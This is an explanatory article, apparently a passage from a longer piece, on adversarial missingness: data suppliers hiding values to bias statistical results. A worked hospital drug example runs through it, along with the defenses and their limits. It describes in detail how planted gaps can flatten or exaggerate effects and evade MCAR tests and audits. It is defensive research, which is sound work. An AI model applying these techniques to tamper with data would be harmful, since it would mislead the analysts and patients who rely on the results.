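| x missing, did not recover | 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.10 | 0.50 × 1/5 = 0.10 |

A test that flags 90% of tables from the first hospital also flags 90% of tables from the second, whether each table has 100 patients or a million.

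The table produced by the attack that exaggerated the drug's benefit could also arise without an attack. A hospital where 75% of patients given the drug recovered, and 25% of those not given it, could produce the same table by losing a fifth of its x values at random.

### Every biased mechanism has an innocent double

The hospital example is a special case of a theorem. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any MNAR model fitted to an incomplete table, some MAR model fits the observed data exactly as well.

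The proof splits the MNAR model into two parts. The first describes what the modeler can see: how often each pattern of gaps occurs, and how the visible values are distributed within it. The second describes how the hidden values are distributed, given the visible ones and the pattern. The second part can't be checked against the data, so Molenberghs and colleagues replace it with a version in which, given the visible values, the hidden values follow the same distribution whatever the pattern. This makes the model MAR and leaves its fit to the observed data unchanged.

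For a table like the hospital's, where only x has gaps, the MAR double has a simple formula. The estimated number of patients with a given x and y is

complete rows with that x and y × (all rows with that y) / (complete rows with that y)

In the attacked table this is 20 × 50/40 = 25 for every group, and the estimated chance of losing x is 10/50, or 20%, so the formula reconstructs the second hospital.

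The 17-gap attack, which hides x only for patients who took the drug and recovered, also has a MAR double. The double hides x for 34% of recovered patients, whether or not they took the drug, and for nobody else. Its slope is −0.006, so a modeler who assumes MAR would conclude that the drug does nothing.

The theorem doesn't make the innocent explanation plausible. *Optimal nonparametric testing of Missing Completely At Random* (Berrett and Samworth, 2022) gives the example of values from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero) in which every negative value is missing. The remaining data look exactly like what random losses would leave from a population with no negative values. Someone who knew that the quantity should follow a bell curve would reject that explanation, but this knowledge has to come from outside the table. Molenberghs and colleagues likewise note that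 formal tests of MAR against MNAR are valid only if the assumed MNAR model is correct.

### What the standard tests can detect

Statisticians have tests for MCAR, the strongest of the usual assumptions. The best known, Little's test from 1988, groups the rows by their pattern of gaps and looks for differences in the average of every variable, according to R Documentation's *na.test*, a help page for the statistical language R. In the attacked hospital table, the recovery rate is 50% both in the rows with x and in the rows without it, so the test statistic is 0, its lowest possible value.

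More elaborate tests would not help here. *Testing MCAR via covariances* (2025) lists tests that also compare covariances or whole distributions between patterns, but the hospital's incomplete rows contain only y, and y has the same distribution in both patterns. More generally, Berrett and Samworth proved that if a single complete population could have produced the visible values in every pattern, no MCAR test can reject MCAR more often than its false-alarm rate.

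This condition is easy to check when some rows are complete. The visible columns must have the same distribution in the incomplete rows as in the complete ones. The 17-gap attack fails this check because all 17 patients whose x is missing recovered. If the gaps were random, the chance of this would be less than one in 600,000.

Tables with no complete rows can fail in a less obvious way. Suppose each row records only two of three columns. The first and third columns have a correlation of 0.71, and so do the second and third, but the first and second have a correlation of −0.71. Each column can have the same distribution wherever it appears, yet no population can have all three correlations. Berrett and Samworth designed a test that can detect such contradictions.

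Many published attacks would probably fail an MCAR test. BLAMM penalizes the number of gaps but not their dependence on visible columns. Koyuncu and colleagues don't seem to have run such a test on their attacked tables. An attacker who expected one could add a penalty for that dependence, but the attack would then need more gaps or have a weaker effect.

But failing the test is poor evidence of an attack, because ordinary tables fail it too. In the census tables that Zhu and colleagues examined, a classifier could use the other attributes to predict the gaps in most columns. False suspicion is even more likely with large tables, because Little's test is very sensitive to sample size, according to R Documentation's *smdi_little*. With 800,000 complete rows and 200,000 incomplete ones, recovery rates of 50% and 50.5% would differ by four standard errors, though the difference might not matter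 in practice.

### Averages, outliers and sources

A modeler who knows the true average of a column can compare it with the recorded average. This could expose the 17-gap attack but not the balanced attack, which leaves the averages unchanged.

The delivered table contains no false values for an outlier filter to find, and the values that mean imputation adds are hard to detect. Each is the column's average, so a filter that looks for extreme values in one column would never flag it. A filter that compares several columns might flag a district with average income and very expensive houses, but it would also flag ordinary gaps in expensive districts.

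Comparing sources is more promising when the attacker controls only some of them. Judging from the overall missingness rates in the Twins experiment, an attacker with half of the rows hid about 49% of their own entries in the two masked columns, and one with three-quarters hid about 15%. The other rows had no gaps. But if the attacker supplies every row, the modeler has nothing to compare. Honest sources also differ, since a small clinic without its own laboratory will have more missing tests than a university hospital.

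The modeler can also fit the model separately for each source. In the earlier example with four hospitals, the malicious one hid x in all 60 of its records that supported the drug. Its 40 complete rows show no recoveries with the drug and no failures without it, a slope of −1, while the other three hospitals have slopes of 0.2. A more careful attacker would use the balanced attack, which gives its hospital a slope of 0. With so few patients, the difference between 0 and 0.2 could easily be chance. But this attack does less harm, lowering the merged slope only from 0.2 to 0.16.

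### Scoring rows against clean data

Data valuation methods use a set of clean validation rows to score how useful each training row is. A modeler can then discard the rows with the lowest scores. In their 2024 preprint, Koyuncu and colleagues tested two such methods, KNN-Shapley and LAVA, as defenses against planted gaps.

KNN-Shapley measures how much each training row helps a nearest-neighbour model predict the validation rows. A row's contribution depends on which other rows are present, so the method uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the contribution over every possible order of adding the rows. Calculating this is far too slow for most models, but for nearest-neighbour models it only requires sorting the training rows by their distance from each validation row. A training row gets a high score if its outcome is similar to those of nearby validation rows and a low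 score if it is very different.

LAVA scores training rows without training a model. It measures the optimal transport distance between the training data and clean validation data, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other, counting differences in both features and labels. It scores each row by how this distance would change if the row had slightly more weight. Rows that would increase the distance get low scores.

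Both methods expect complete rows. Koyuncu and colleagues knew of no valuation method for incomplete data, so they filled the gaps with column means and scored the filled rows. The gaps came from attacks designed to target modelers who drop incomplete rows. As before, the attacker wanted a feature's average p-value to be above 0.05.

On the house-price data, KNN-Shapley made income significant again only after the modeler discarded 30% of the rows, or about 5,000 districts. Even with this defense, the coefficients were six to seven times closer to the attacker's target than to the values from the complete data. On the wine data, LAVA lowered the average p-value for alcohol to about 0.1 after the modeler discarded half of the rows, so the attack still succeeded. These are single tests of each method, but in both cases a modeler would have discarded a lot of true data for little benefit.

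The hospital table suggests why such methods struggle. After mean imputation, the 20 filled rows match clean records worst, since no real patient has x = 0.5. A method that discards those rows first leaves the 80 complete rows, which are all genuine but still have a slope of 0, because removing rows doesn't restore the hidden values.

The validation data must also be complete and outside the attacker's control. A modeler with such data can use them more directly.

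### Testing on complete records

In the preprint, Koyuncu and colleagues kept 10% to 20% of each dataset complete and out of the attacker's reach as an audit set. The table shows audit-set scores for the model fitted to complete data, the attacker's target model, and models trained on data with planted or random gaps. The attacker designed the planted gaps for the method the modeler used. For house prices and diabetes, the score is the mean squared error divided by the outcome's variance, so lower is better. For wine and credit, it is accuracy.

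| Dataset | Handling of gaps | Complete data | Attacker's target | Planted gaps | Random gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (error) | Mean imputation | 0.424 | 0.594 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Diabetes (error) | Dropping rows | 0.541 | 0.557 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Wine quality (accuracy) | Mean imputation | 0.724 | 0.722 | 0.721 | 0.721 |
| Credit risk (accuracy) | Mean imputation | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.796 |

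An audit of predictions would probably expose the house-price attack, but it would be useless on the wine data. The audit set has about 1,300 wines, so the complete-data model and the attacker's target differ by only two or three wines. Even an auditor who knew that an honest model would score exactly 72.4% would need nearly 200,000 wines for an even chance of noticing the drop to 72.2%. The credit audit set has only 100 applicants, and the difference there is two people.

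An attack can even raise accuracy. When the modeler dropped incomplete rows from the wine data, accuracy was 0.737 with gaps designed to attack mean imputation and 0.725 with random gaps.

A modeler also needs to know what a good score would be. An error of 0.59 looks bad next to 0.42, but someone who has only the attacked table has never seen the model that scores 0.42 and might conclude that house prices are hard to predict.

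Fitting a new model to the audit set and comparing coefficients solves part of this problem. The wine audit set is a quarter the size of the training set, so the coefficient for alcohol should still be about seven standard errors from zero. A coefficient close to zero in the delivered data would then be a clear warning, even though the predictions show no sign of trouble. This works less well with small audit sets. With 100 applicants, the coefficient for the installment rate would be only a little over one standard error from zero, and the credit model has coefficients for 48 inputs to estimate.

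The main difficulty is obtaining complete records that the supplier never handled. Splitting the delivered table doesn't provide them. If the modeler set aside some of the complete rows from the attacked hospital table, half of the patients in those rows would have recovered, whether or not they took the drug. A model that predicted a 50% chance of recovery for everyone would therefore appear perfectly calibrated.

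### Looking up a sample of the missing values

The modeler can check more directly by picking gaps at random and looking up the true values, for example in the patients' original charts. No published experiment seems to have tested this on planted gaps, but the hospital table shows how it would work.

An imputer fitted to the attacked table predicts that half of the patients with a missing x took the drug, whether or not they recovered. But all ten who recovered took it, and none of the ten others did. A modeler who checked six of these patients' charts would find that treatment matched outcome in all six. If the imputer were right, six charts would all match or all mismatch only about 3% of the time.

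The number of charts the modeler needs depends on how wrong the imputer's predictions are, not on the size of the table. With 10,000 patients and 2,000 hidden values in the same proportions, six charts would still be enough. Ordinary gaps make planted ones harder to detect. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 patients has already lost 30% of its x values at random and then hides enough of the rest to flatten the slope. Planted gaps are then about a third of all gaps, and the modeler needs about 18 charts for an even chance of detecting the problem.

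Tracing each value takes time and access, and some values cannot be recovered, such as a temperature that a sensor failed to record. Any charts that cannot be found may be the ones that matter most. The modeler also has to get the values without going through the supplier, who could invent them or claim that the awkward ones are lost. Tracing cannot detect missing rows, because a supplier who deletes whole records leaves no gaps to sample.

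A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone planted the gaps. In the survey where heavier men declined to give their weight, following up with those men would show an average of 94 kg instead of the 74 kg the imputer predicted, even though no one attacked the survey. The distinction may not matter much to the modeler, since the filled values are wrong in both cases.

### Checking against an independent source

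Sometimes an event or another dataset reveals what the missing values must have been. Molenberghs and colleagues give an example from Slovenia. Four weeks before the country's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia, the government asked people in a survey whether they supported independence and whether they would vote. Staying at home would count as a no in the plebiscite. Many people answered "don't know" to one or both questions.

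Nine models of the missing answers gave estimates of the yes vote from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four fitted the observed answers perfectly, so the survey data weren't enough to determine which of them was right. The actual result was 88.5%. The MAR estimate from the two main questions was 89.2%, and an earlier analysis that also used a question about secession gave 88.3%. Dropping the incomplete rows gave 92.8%.

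Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using MAR as the main assumption. That seems reasonable for a survey in which people skipped questions for ordinary reasons, but less so for a table from a malicious supplier, who can choose gaps that make the MAR answer wrong.

Few modelers have a national vote to check against, and a matching total would not show that the relationship between treatment and outcome is correct. If the hospital's pharmacy reported that it had supplied the drug to 50 patients, this would agree with the balanced attack, in which half of the recorded x values are 1. The modeler needs a source that contains both the treatment and the outcome, or one that can be matched to individual patients. Records from another hospital would contain both, but its patients might respond differently to the drug, so a different slope would not necessarily indicate an attack.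 The second source must also be independent of the first, because a vendor that sells both datasets can leave the same patients out of each.

### Signed statements that a value was never collected

Koyuncu and colleagues note that signing the data doesn't stop a middleman from leaving values out. The source might be able to fix this by signing its gaps too. If a nurse never took a patient's blood pressure, the hospital's system would sign a statement that it had no reading for that patient at that time. A middleman who removed a real reading couldn't produce such a statement, so the modeler would see an unexplained gap.

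This proposal is untested and would take a lot of work. Every source would have to decide whether each field has a value and sign the answer when it collects the record. In the intensive-care data from the backdoor experiments, about 57% of entries were missing, so sources would sign more absences than measurements. Older records would have no signed statements. Each source would also have to sign a list of its records, or a supplier could still delete whole rows unnoticed.

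A power cut, a lost file and a deliberate omission would still leave the same unexplained gap, because a monitor without power can't sign anything. A signed absence shows only that the source reported no value. A hospital that signs its own records could falsely claim that it never measured something, or choose not to measure patients whose results it doesn't want.

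## What limits the damage?

Researchers have long worked on methods for incomplete data that assume little or nothing about why values are missing. Most of these researchers had ordinary gaps in mind, and Koyuncu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no defenses existed for adversarial missingness. But some of the methods' guarantees hold no matter who created the gaps, so a modeler can rely on them without first recognizing an attack, though the answers are usually less definite.

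### Trying every possible fill

After the balanced attack on the hospital table, x is missing for ten patients who recovered and ten who did not. Each missing value is 0 or 1, so the modeler can calculate the slope for every possible fill. Only the number of ones in each group matters, so there are 11 × 11 = 121 cases. The slope is highest, at 0.2, if all ten recovered patients took the drug and none of the other ten did, and lowest, at −0.2, in the opposite case. The modeler therefore can't tell whether patients did better or worse with the drug.

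| Which 20 values of x are missing | Slope after dropping rows | Range over all fills |
|---|---|---|
| Random (typical draw) | 0.20 | −0.04 to 0.36 |
| 10 took it and recovered, 10 did neither | 0 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| 10 took it and did not recover, 10 recovered without it | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.60 |

The true slope is 0.2 in every line, and every range must include it because the true values are among the fills the modeler tries. The method works only if the visible entries are true and the list of possible values is complete, but it requires no assumption about the missingness mechanism.

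In both attacks, the true value is at one end of the range because the supplier hid only patients whose data would have shifted the result in the same direction. The middle of the range is therefore not a safe guess.

These bounds are more useful against the exaggerating attack. A modeler who drops the incomplete rows would report a slope of 0.5, which is too high. The range of 0.2 to 0.6 still contains the true slope and shows that no set of hidden values could reverse the slope's sign. However, the range doesn't account for chance variation, and with only 100 patients a slope of 0.2 is barely significant.

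The first line of the table shows that twenty random gaps also leave the sign unknown. To avoid a wrong answer on attacked data, the modeler gives up a correct one when nobody has tampered with the data.

Bounds can also cover deleted rows if the modeler knows how many rows there should be. If the hospital had deleted the 20 rows, a modeler who expected 100 patients could try every combination of x and y for the missing ones and would again get bounds of −0.2 to 0.2. Without a reliable count, the modeler can't limit what the missing rows might contain.

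A column with no natural limits causes a similar problem. In the survey where the heavier men declined to answer, the mean has no upper limit unless the modeler can set one on weight. If the modeler is sure that every man weighs between 50 and 150 kg, the mean must be between 66 and 91 kg. That range includes the true mean of 77 kg but is too wide for most purposes.

The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach since about 1990 under the name partial identification. A quantity is partially identified if unlimited data would narrow it down to a range but not to a single value. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (Verchand, Pensia and colleagues, 2026) cites his work for the point that MNAR data typically have too many possible explanations to determine a population's parameters. Collecting more data doesn't narrow the range if the share of missing values stays the same.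 With 10,000 patients and 2,000 hidden values in the balanced pattern, the range would still be −0.2 to 0.2.

### How far from MAR?

Sensitivity analysis is a milder version of the same idea. It starts from an ordinary estimate, usually one that assumes MAR, and measures how different the hidden values would have to be to overturn it.

Among the patients whose x is visible in the table with 20 random gaps, 60% of those who recovered took the drug, compared with 40% of those who did not recover. If the same shares hold for the patients whose x is hidden, the slope is 0.2. It would fall to zero if, for example, only one of the ten hidden patients who recovered had taken the drug, and nine of the ten who did not recover had. A computer fault that erased values at random would almost never produce such a reversal, so a modeler who believed that such a fault caused the gaps could keep the result.

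An attacker could easily produce a large departure from missing at random (MAR). Suppose the drug is slightly harmful. Of the 50 patients who took it, 24 recovered, and of the 50 who didn't, 26 recovered, for a slope of −0.04. The supplier then hides x, whether a patient took the drug, for ten of the 26 who took it and didn't recover and ten of the 26 who recovered without it. The modeler receives exactly the same table as in the earlier example and finds a slope of 0.2. When the supplier may be malicious, the modeler can't dismiss such a departure as implausible, so sensitivity analysis can no longer narrow the worst-case bounds.

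The data can still bound the true slope if something limits the supplier's influence. One approach is to summarize that influence in a number, Γ, which Verchand and colleagues relate to conditions that Paul Rosenbaum introduced in causal inference in 1987. In their version, each kind of row's share of the visible data can differ from its true share by at most a factor of Γ. In the balanced attack, the four groups are equally common among the complete rows, so the true slope must be between −(1 − 1/Γ) and 1 − 1/Γ. If Γ is 1.1, the range is −0.09 to 0.09. The actual attack raised each smaller group's share from 20% to 25%, a factor of 1.25, which again gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. A modeler who chose 1.1 would therefore have excluded the true slope. The modeler can't determine the right Γ from the table and has to choose it using knowledge of what the supplier could do.

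### Predictions that no fill can change

A modeler who only needs predictions can simply ask whether the missing values affect a particular prediction. In *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information*, Karlaš, Li and colleagues (2020) call a prediction certain if the classifier would give the same answer however the modeler filled the gaps in the training table. Checking every possible table is normally impractical, because just twenty incomplete rows with five candidate values each give about 95 trillion of them.

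For nearest-neighbour classifiers with two classes, their MinMax algorithm avoids this search. Suppose a modeler wants to predict whether a 50-year-old patient will recover, using the single most similar patient in the table. Patient A is 48 and recovered. Patient B is 55 and did not. Patient C did not recover either, and C's age is missing, with candidates of 30, 51 and 70. The algorithm works as follows:

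1. For every training row, find the candidate closest to the new case and the one farthest from it.
2. Build the table most favorable to "recovered". Rows with that label take their closest candidate, and all other rows take their farthest. Here C becomes 30 or 70, so A is the nearest patient and the prediction is "recovered".
3. Build the table most favorable to "did not recover" in the same way. C becomes 51 and is now the nearest patient, so the prediction is "did not recover".
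4. If only one label can win in its own most favorable table, the prediction is certain. Here both can win, so it is not.

This works because moving a label's own rows closer and the other rows farther away can only help that label. A label that loses even then will lose however the missing values are filled in. For the 20 incomplete rows, the algorithm computes 100 distances instead of checking 95 trillion possible tables.

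A slower algorithm, SortScan, also handles more than two classes and counts how many of the possible tables give each answer. In the example, two of the three candidate ages for C give "recovered" and one gives "did not recover". Karlaš and colleagues use these counts in CPClean, a cleaning tool that selects missing values for a person to look up. It picks the row whose true value should most reduce uncertainty in predictions on a complete validation set, then repeats until all those predictions are certain.

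CPClean was tested on four datasets with a three-nearest-neighbour classifier. The default fill replaced missing numbers with the column mean and missing categories with the most common value. "Gap closed" is the share of the accuracy lost under the default fill that CPClean recovered.

| Dataset | Accuracy, default fill | Accuracy, true values | Incomplete rows looked up | Gap closed | Gap closed after looking up 20% |
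|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyProduct | 0.589 | 0.668 | 64% | 99% | 72% |
| Supreme | 0.877 | 0.968 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Bank | 0.558 | 0.643 | 93% | 102% | 52% |
| Puma | 0.747 | 0.794 | 63% | 102% | 40% |

BoostClean, an automatic tool that used the same validation set, closed between 1% and 28% of the gap. So looking up missing values helped a great deal, but on three of the datasets CPClean had to look up most of them before every validation prediction was certain. The lookups were also simulated by choosing the candidate nearest to the known true value.

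None of these tests involved gaps planted by an attacker. BabyProduct had real gaps, probably left by the script that collected the data. In the other three datasets, Karlaš and colleagues removed values more often from important columns and described this as MNAR. But a gap's probability depended on its column and not on the missing value, so by Rubin's definitions these gaps were MCAR.

In principle, certainty holds under attack too, because a supplier who hid values can't have changed a prediction that stays the same under every possible fill. But the algorithm checks only a list of candidate fills, which the supplier can influence. For a numerical column, CPClean uses the minimum, 25th percentile, mean, 75th percentile and maximum of the visible values, so someone who hides every age above 70 also removes those ages from the candidates. The algorithm can also miss values between the candidates.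 If the list for patient C contained only 30 and 70, it would classify the prediction as certain, although C might be 51. A modeler who expects an attack should use the full range of possible values, which would leave fewer predictions certain.

The definition also assumes that every label is known, and it doesn't cover coefficients. A modeler who wants to know whether a drug works needs a guarantee about the model itself. *Certain and Approximately Certain Models for Statistical Learning*, a 2024 paper, defines two such guarantees. A certain model fits best under every possible fill, and an approximately certain model is close to the best under every fill. If a certain model exists, the complete data would have given the same model, so the hidden values don't matter. The attacked hospital table has no certain model, because the fitted slope depends on the fill.

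*Certain and Approximately Certain Models for Statistical Learning* (2024) reports that the Communities dataset, with 1,494 incomplete rows, had no certain model but did have an approximately certain one, and checking for it took about four seconds. The Air-Quality dataset, with 6,544 incomplete rows, had neither. A successful attack on a coefficient will usually leave a table like Air-Quality, where the check shows the modeler that the gaps matter but doesn't supply a model.

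*Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) describes a way to get a range of models instead. It represents all the possible datasets at once as a zonotope, a geometric shape defined by a center and a set of adjustable terms. In the hospital table, for example, a missing x becomes 0.5 + 0.5e, where e can be anything from −1 to 1. The learning algorithm runs once on these expressions instead of once per dataset. It returns a set of parameters that includes every model the possible datasets could produce, but the set may also include models that none of them could produce, so the range can be wider than necessary. For the hospital table, it would be at least as wide as −0.2 to 0.2.

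### What can an estimator achieve?

Worst-case bounds are wide because they allow every hidden value to be anything. Statisticians have recently studied a less extreme case, in which an attacker influences only some of the rows and the data are known to follow a particular kind of distribution.

In *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random*, Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2024) compare two kinds of interference. In both, a share ε of the rows is open to attack, and each of the other rows stays visible with probability q, regardless of its values. Arbitrary contamination lets the attacker put anything in the exposed rows, including false values, while what they call realisable contamination only lets the attacker hide true values.

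When the goal is to estimate the mean of Gaussian data, an attacker who can falsify values can do much more damage than one who can only hide them. With falsified values, the error stays above a minimum however many rows there are. No estimator can guarantee a finite error once ε, the fraction of rows the attacker controls, reaches q/(1 + q), where q is the fraction of the other rows that are observed. This threshold is one half if no other rows are missing. If the attacker can only hide values, the error can shrink toward zero as the table grows, even when the attacker can interfere with most of the rows.

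*High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) describes an attacker who hides data by choosing, for each possible value, a probability of up to ε that it goes missing. If ε is one half and there are no other gaps, each value still appears at least half as often as it truly occurs. Two bell curves with the same spread but different centers differ by less than a factor of two near the middle, so the attacker can make one look like the other there. Far enough out in the tails, they differ by more than a factor of two, which is more than the permitted hiding can disguise.

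However, few rows are that far out. If the two centers are half a standard deviation apart, about one row in 20 is far enough into the upper tail to reveal the attacker. The share falls to about one in 5,500 when the centers are 0.2 standard deviations apart, and to fewer than one in 100 billion when they are 0.1 apart.

Accuracy therefore improves extremely slowly. For a table with d columns and a constant ε, Verchand and colleagues show that an error of ρ standard deviations requires roughly

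n ≈ d × e^(1/ρ²)

rows, ignoring constants. Halving the error means raising the number of rows per column to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. With random gaps, four times as many rows would be enough.

The estimators that reach this limit also take time that grows exponentially with the number of columns. Verchand et al. and Diakonikolas et al. both give evidence that fast algorithms need far more data, about d^(1/ρ²) rows. Their proofs cover several broad families of algorithms, including those that use the data only through averages, but not all algorithms.

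Linear regression is easier. Verchand and colleagues give a fast method that comes close to the best possible error even when a row's chance of going missing depends on both its features and its outcome, the kind of missingness that biases slope estimates. The error still falls very slowly, and the proof assumes that whole rows go missing, the features are independent and Gaussian, and the noise is Gaussian.

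The hospital table doesn't meet those conditions, because x and y are always 0 or 1 and have no tails. The balanced attack hides a third of two groups, so it fits the model with ε = 1/3. The random losses at the second hospital also fit the model and produce the same table, so no estimator could distinguish the attack from the random losses, however many patients there were.

Weaker assumptions about the data also weaken the guarantee. Ma and colleagues find that when a distribution is known only to have finite variance, some error is unavoidable even if the attacker can only hide values. If the attacker influences 10% of the rows and no other values are missing, this minimum error is about 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.33 if the attacker can falsify values, again ignoring constants.

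The theory also assumes a limit on the attacker's chance of hiding each kind of row, not just on the total number of gaps. A supplier who provides a random tenth of the rows meets this condition, but one who provides every row and hides a tenth of them does not. The second supplier could hide the entire tail of the distribution, which the best estimators depend on.

*Parametric MMD Estimation with Missing Values* (2025) describes an attacker who sees which values will be observed and then changes a limited share of those choices. One simple estimator averages the smallest and largest observed values. The attacker can ruin it by removing only the smallest values, however small that share is. The best accuracy that any method could guarantee against this attacker is an open question.

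Most other problems in this area are open too. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of unsolved problems, lists regression and covariance estimation among the tasks to study, and describes the best rates and fast algorithms as unknown in most settings. It also mentions the crude alternative of filling every gap with an arbitrary value and then using an estimator designed to tolerate outliers. This works because such an estimator can handle some false values, but it makes no use of the fact that the attacker only hid true ones, so it can be much less accurate than necessary.

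Redundant columns can also improve accuracy. *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption* (2020) concludes that when the data contain redundancy, one should repair the corrupted rows before estimating anything. The pharmacy record that partly restored the hospital's slope is a simple example.

### Modeling why the values are missing

Some imputers are designed to learn the missingness mechanism along with the data. Ipsen, Mattei and Frellsen introduced one of these, a neural network called not-MIWAE, in 2021. If such a model learned that heavier men tend to withhold their weight, it could fill those gaps with higher values than it would estimate from the reported weights alone.

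These models need extra assumptions because they can't identify an MNAR mechanism from the table alone. According to Koyuncu and colleagues, not-MIWAE and a similar model by Ma and Zhang assume that, given all of a row's true values, its entries go missing independently of one another. An attacker can break this assumption by hiding several columns together. In the rejection-sampling attack of 2023, a row that fails a random test loses all of its masked columns at once, so a row with one gap is much more likely to have another, even among rows with identical true values.

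An attacker who hides values in only one column doesn't need to violate the assumption. It restricts how gaps in different columns are related, so it rules nothing out when only one column is incomplete. Both explanations of the hospital table satisfy it, and choosing between them would require a further restriction on the data or the missingness mechanism. A restriction that favored random losses would favor the wrong explanation.

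A third model, by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, assumes that among rows with the same pattern of gaps, the hidden values are independent of the visible ones. This is false in the attacked hospital table. Among the patients with a missing x, all ten who recovered had taken the drug and none of the others had. A modeler who made this assumption would treat these patients as equally likely to have taken the drug whether or not they recovered, and would get a slope of 0 whatever share of them the model assigned to the drug.

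Koyuncu and colleagues expect models such as not-MIWAE to be somewhat robust to their attacks, but they don't report a test in the published paper, and they add that the models' assumptions could limit how well they work. The expectation is reasonable for attacks designed against mean imputation. But a data supplier who knew that the modeler used not-MIWAE could instead look for patterns of missing values that violate its assumptions.

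### Testing the pipeline before an attack

A modeler can also attack their own pipeline before an attacker does, using SAVAGE, a publicly available stress-testing tool from Zhu and colleagues. The modeler starts with a trusted table that has few gaps and chooses which columns might lose values and how many. The tool then searches for the most damaging rule for removing those values. Repeating the search with different imputers and models shows which combination suffers the least damage in its worst case. On the US census data, this would have led a modeler to choose nearest-neighbour imputation over the median.

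The tool also lets users rule out implausible errors, using past error rates, regulations or the pipeline's own validation checks. These limits make sense when testing for accidental errors, but a malicious supplier doesn't have to stay within past error rates. Someone testing for attacks should keep only the limits that the pipeline enforces. For example, a rule that rejects any column with more than 10% of its values missing also restricts an attacker.

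A bad result proves that the pipeline is vulnerable to the pattern tested, but a good result is weaker evidence that the pipeline is safe, because SAVAGE can't represent every pattern. The test also doesn't show whether someone has already attacked the data in use.

### Rules for suppliers

Rules about what data suppliers may deliver can limit an attack without changing the model. No published work seems to have tested any of the following rules against planted gaps, but the hospital table shows what some of them could achieve.

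A cap on gaps limits the damage roughly in proportion to how strict it is. If the modeler accepted at most four gaps in the hospital's x column and dropped the incomplete rows, the supplier could only move the slope to a value between about 0.17 and 0.25. The cap should apply to each column and each supplier separately. A cap on the whole table could have let through the attack on the cell-signaling data, because the gaps were all in three columns.

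A cap on missing values would have to be low. Attacks on mean imputation needed gaps in only about 5% of one column in the wine and credit data. Zhu and colleagues report severe damage from structured errors in around 5% of the data, though their errors include wrong labels and missing rows as well as missing values. Few hospitals could meet such a limit for laboratory tests. A strict cap also gives a supplier a reason to delete whole rows, so the modeler would need an independent count of how many rows to expect.

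Limiting how much of the table comes from any one supplier is less demanding. If the modeler drops incomplete rows, an attacker must control about a third of the rows to flatten the hospital's slope, so none of four equal and independent suppliers could do it alone. This protection depends on how the modeler handles missing values. With mean imputation, controlling a quarter of the Twins data was enough to reverse the sign of most of the estimates.

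Controlling when suppliers deliver data could help more. Gaps usually bias a slope only if they depend on the outcome, so a modeler could require suppliers to deliver each patient's treatment and test results before anyone knows whether the patient recovered, and refuse later deletions. The supplier could still hide values, but not according to the outcome. This works less well if the supplier can predict outcomes from information that isn't in the table, as a doctor might after seeing that a patient is dying.

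Another safeguard is to require suppliers to give a reason for each gap, such as "not ordered", "patient refused" or "device failed". A dishonest supplier can lie, but specific lies are easier to check than blank cells. If a hospital blames a broken device for missing readings on a certain day, other patients' readings from that device should be missing too. Honest reasons also help with sensitivity analysis, because a patient's refusal is more likely to depend on the missing value than a power cut is.

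### Comparing several remedies

The easiest precaution is to fit the model several times, once without the incomplete rows and once with each of several imputers. If the conclusions differ, they depend on how the modeler handles missing values, and the modeler should not rely on any one version.

Comparing remedies would have raised a warning on the two larger datasets in Koyuncu and colleagues' p-value experiments. Every attack on house prices or wine quality left the targeted feature significant under at least one of the four remedies they compared. The comparison would have missed the attacks on the credit data, which had only 1,000 rows, because all four remedies agreed that the installment rate was insignificant, whichever method the attack targeted. It would also miss the balanced hospital attack, because the common remedies all learn how x and y are related from the same 80 complete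 rows.
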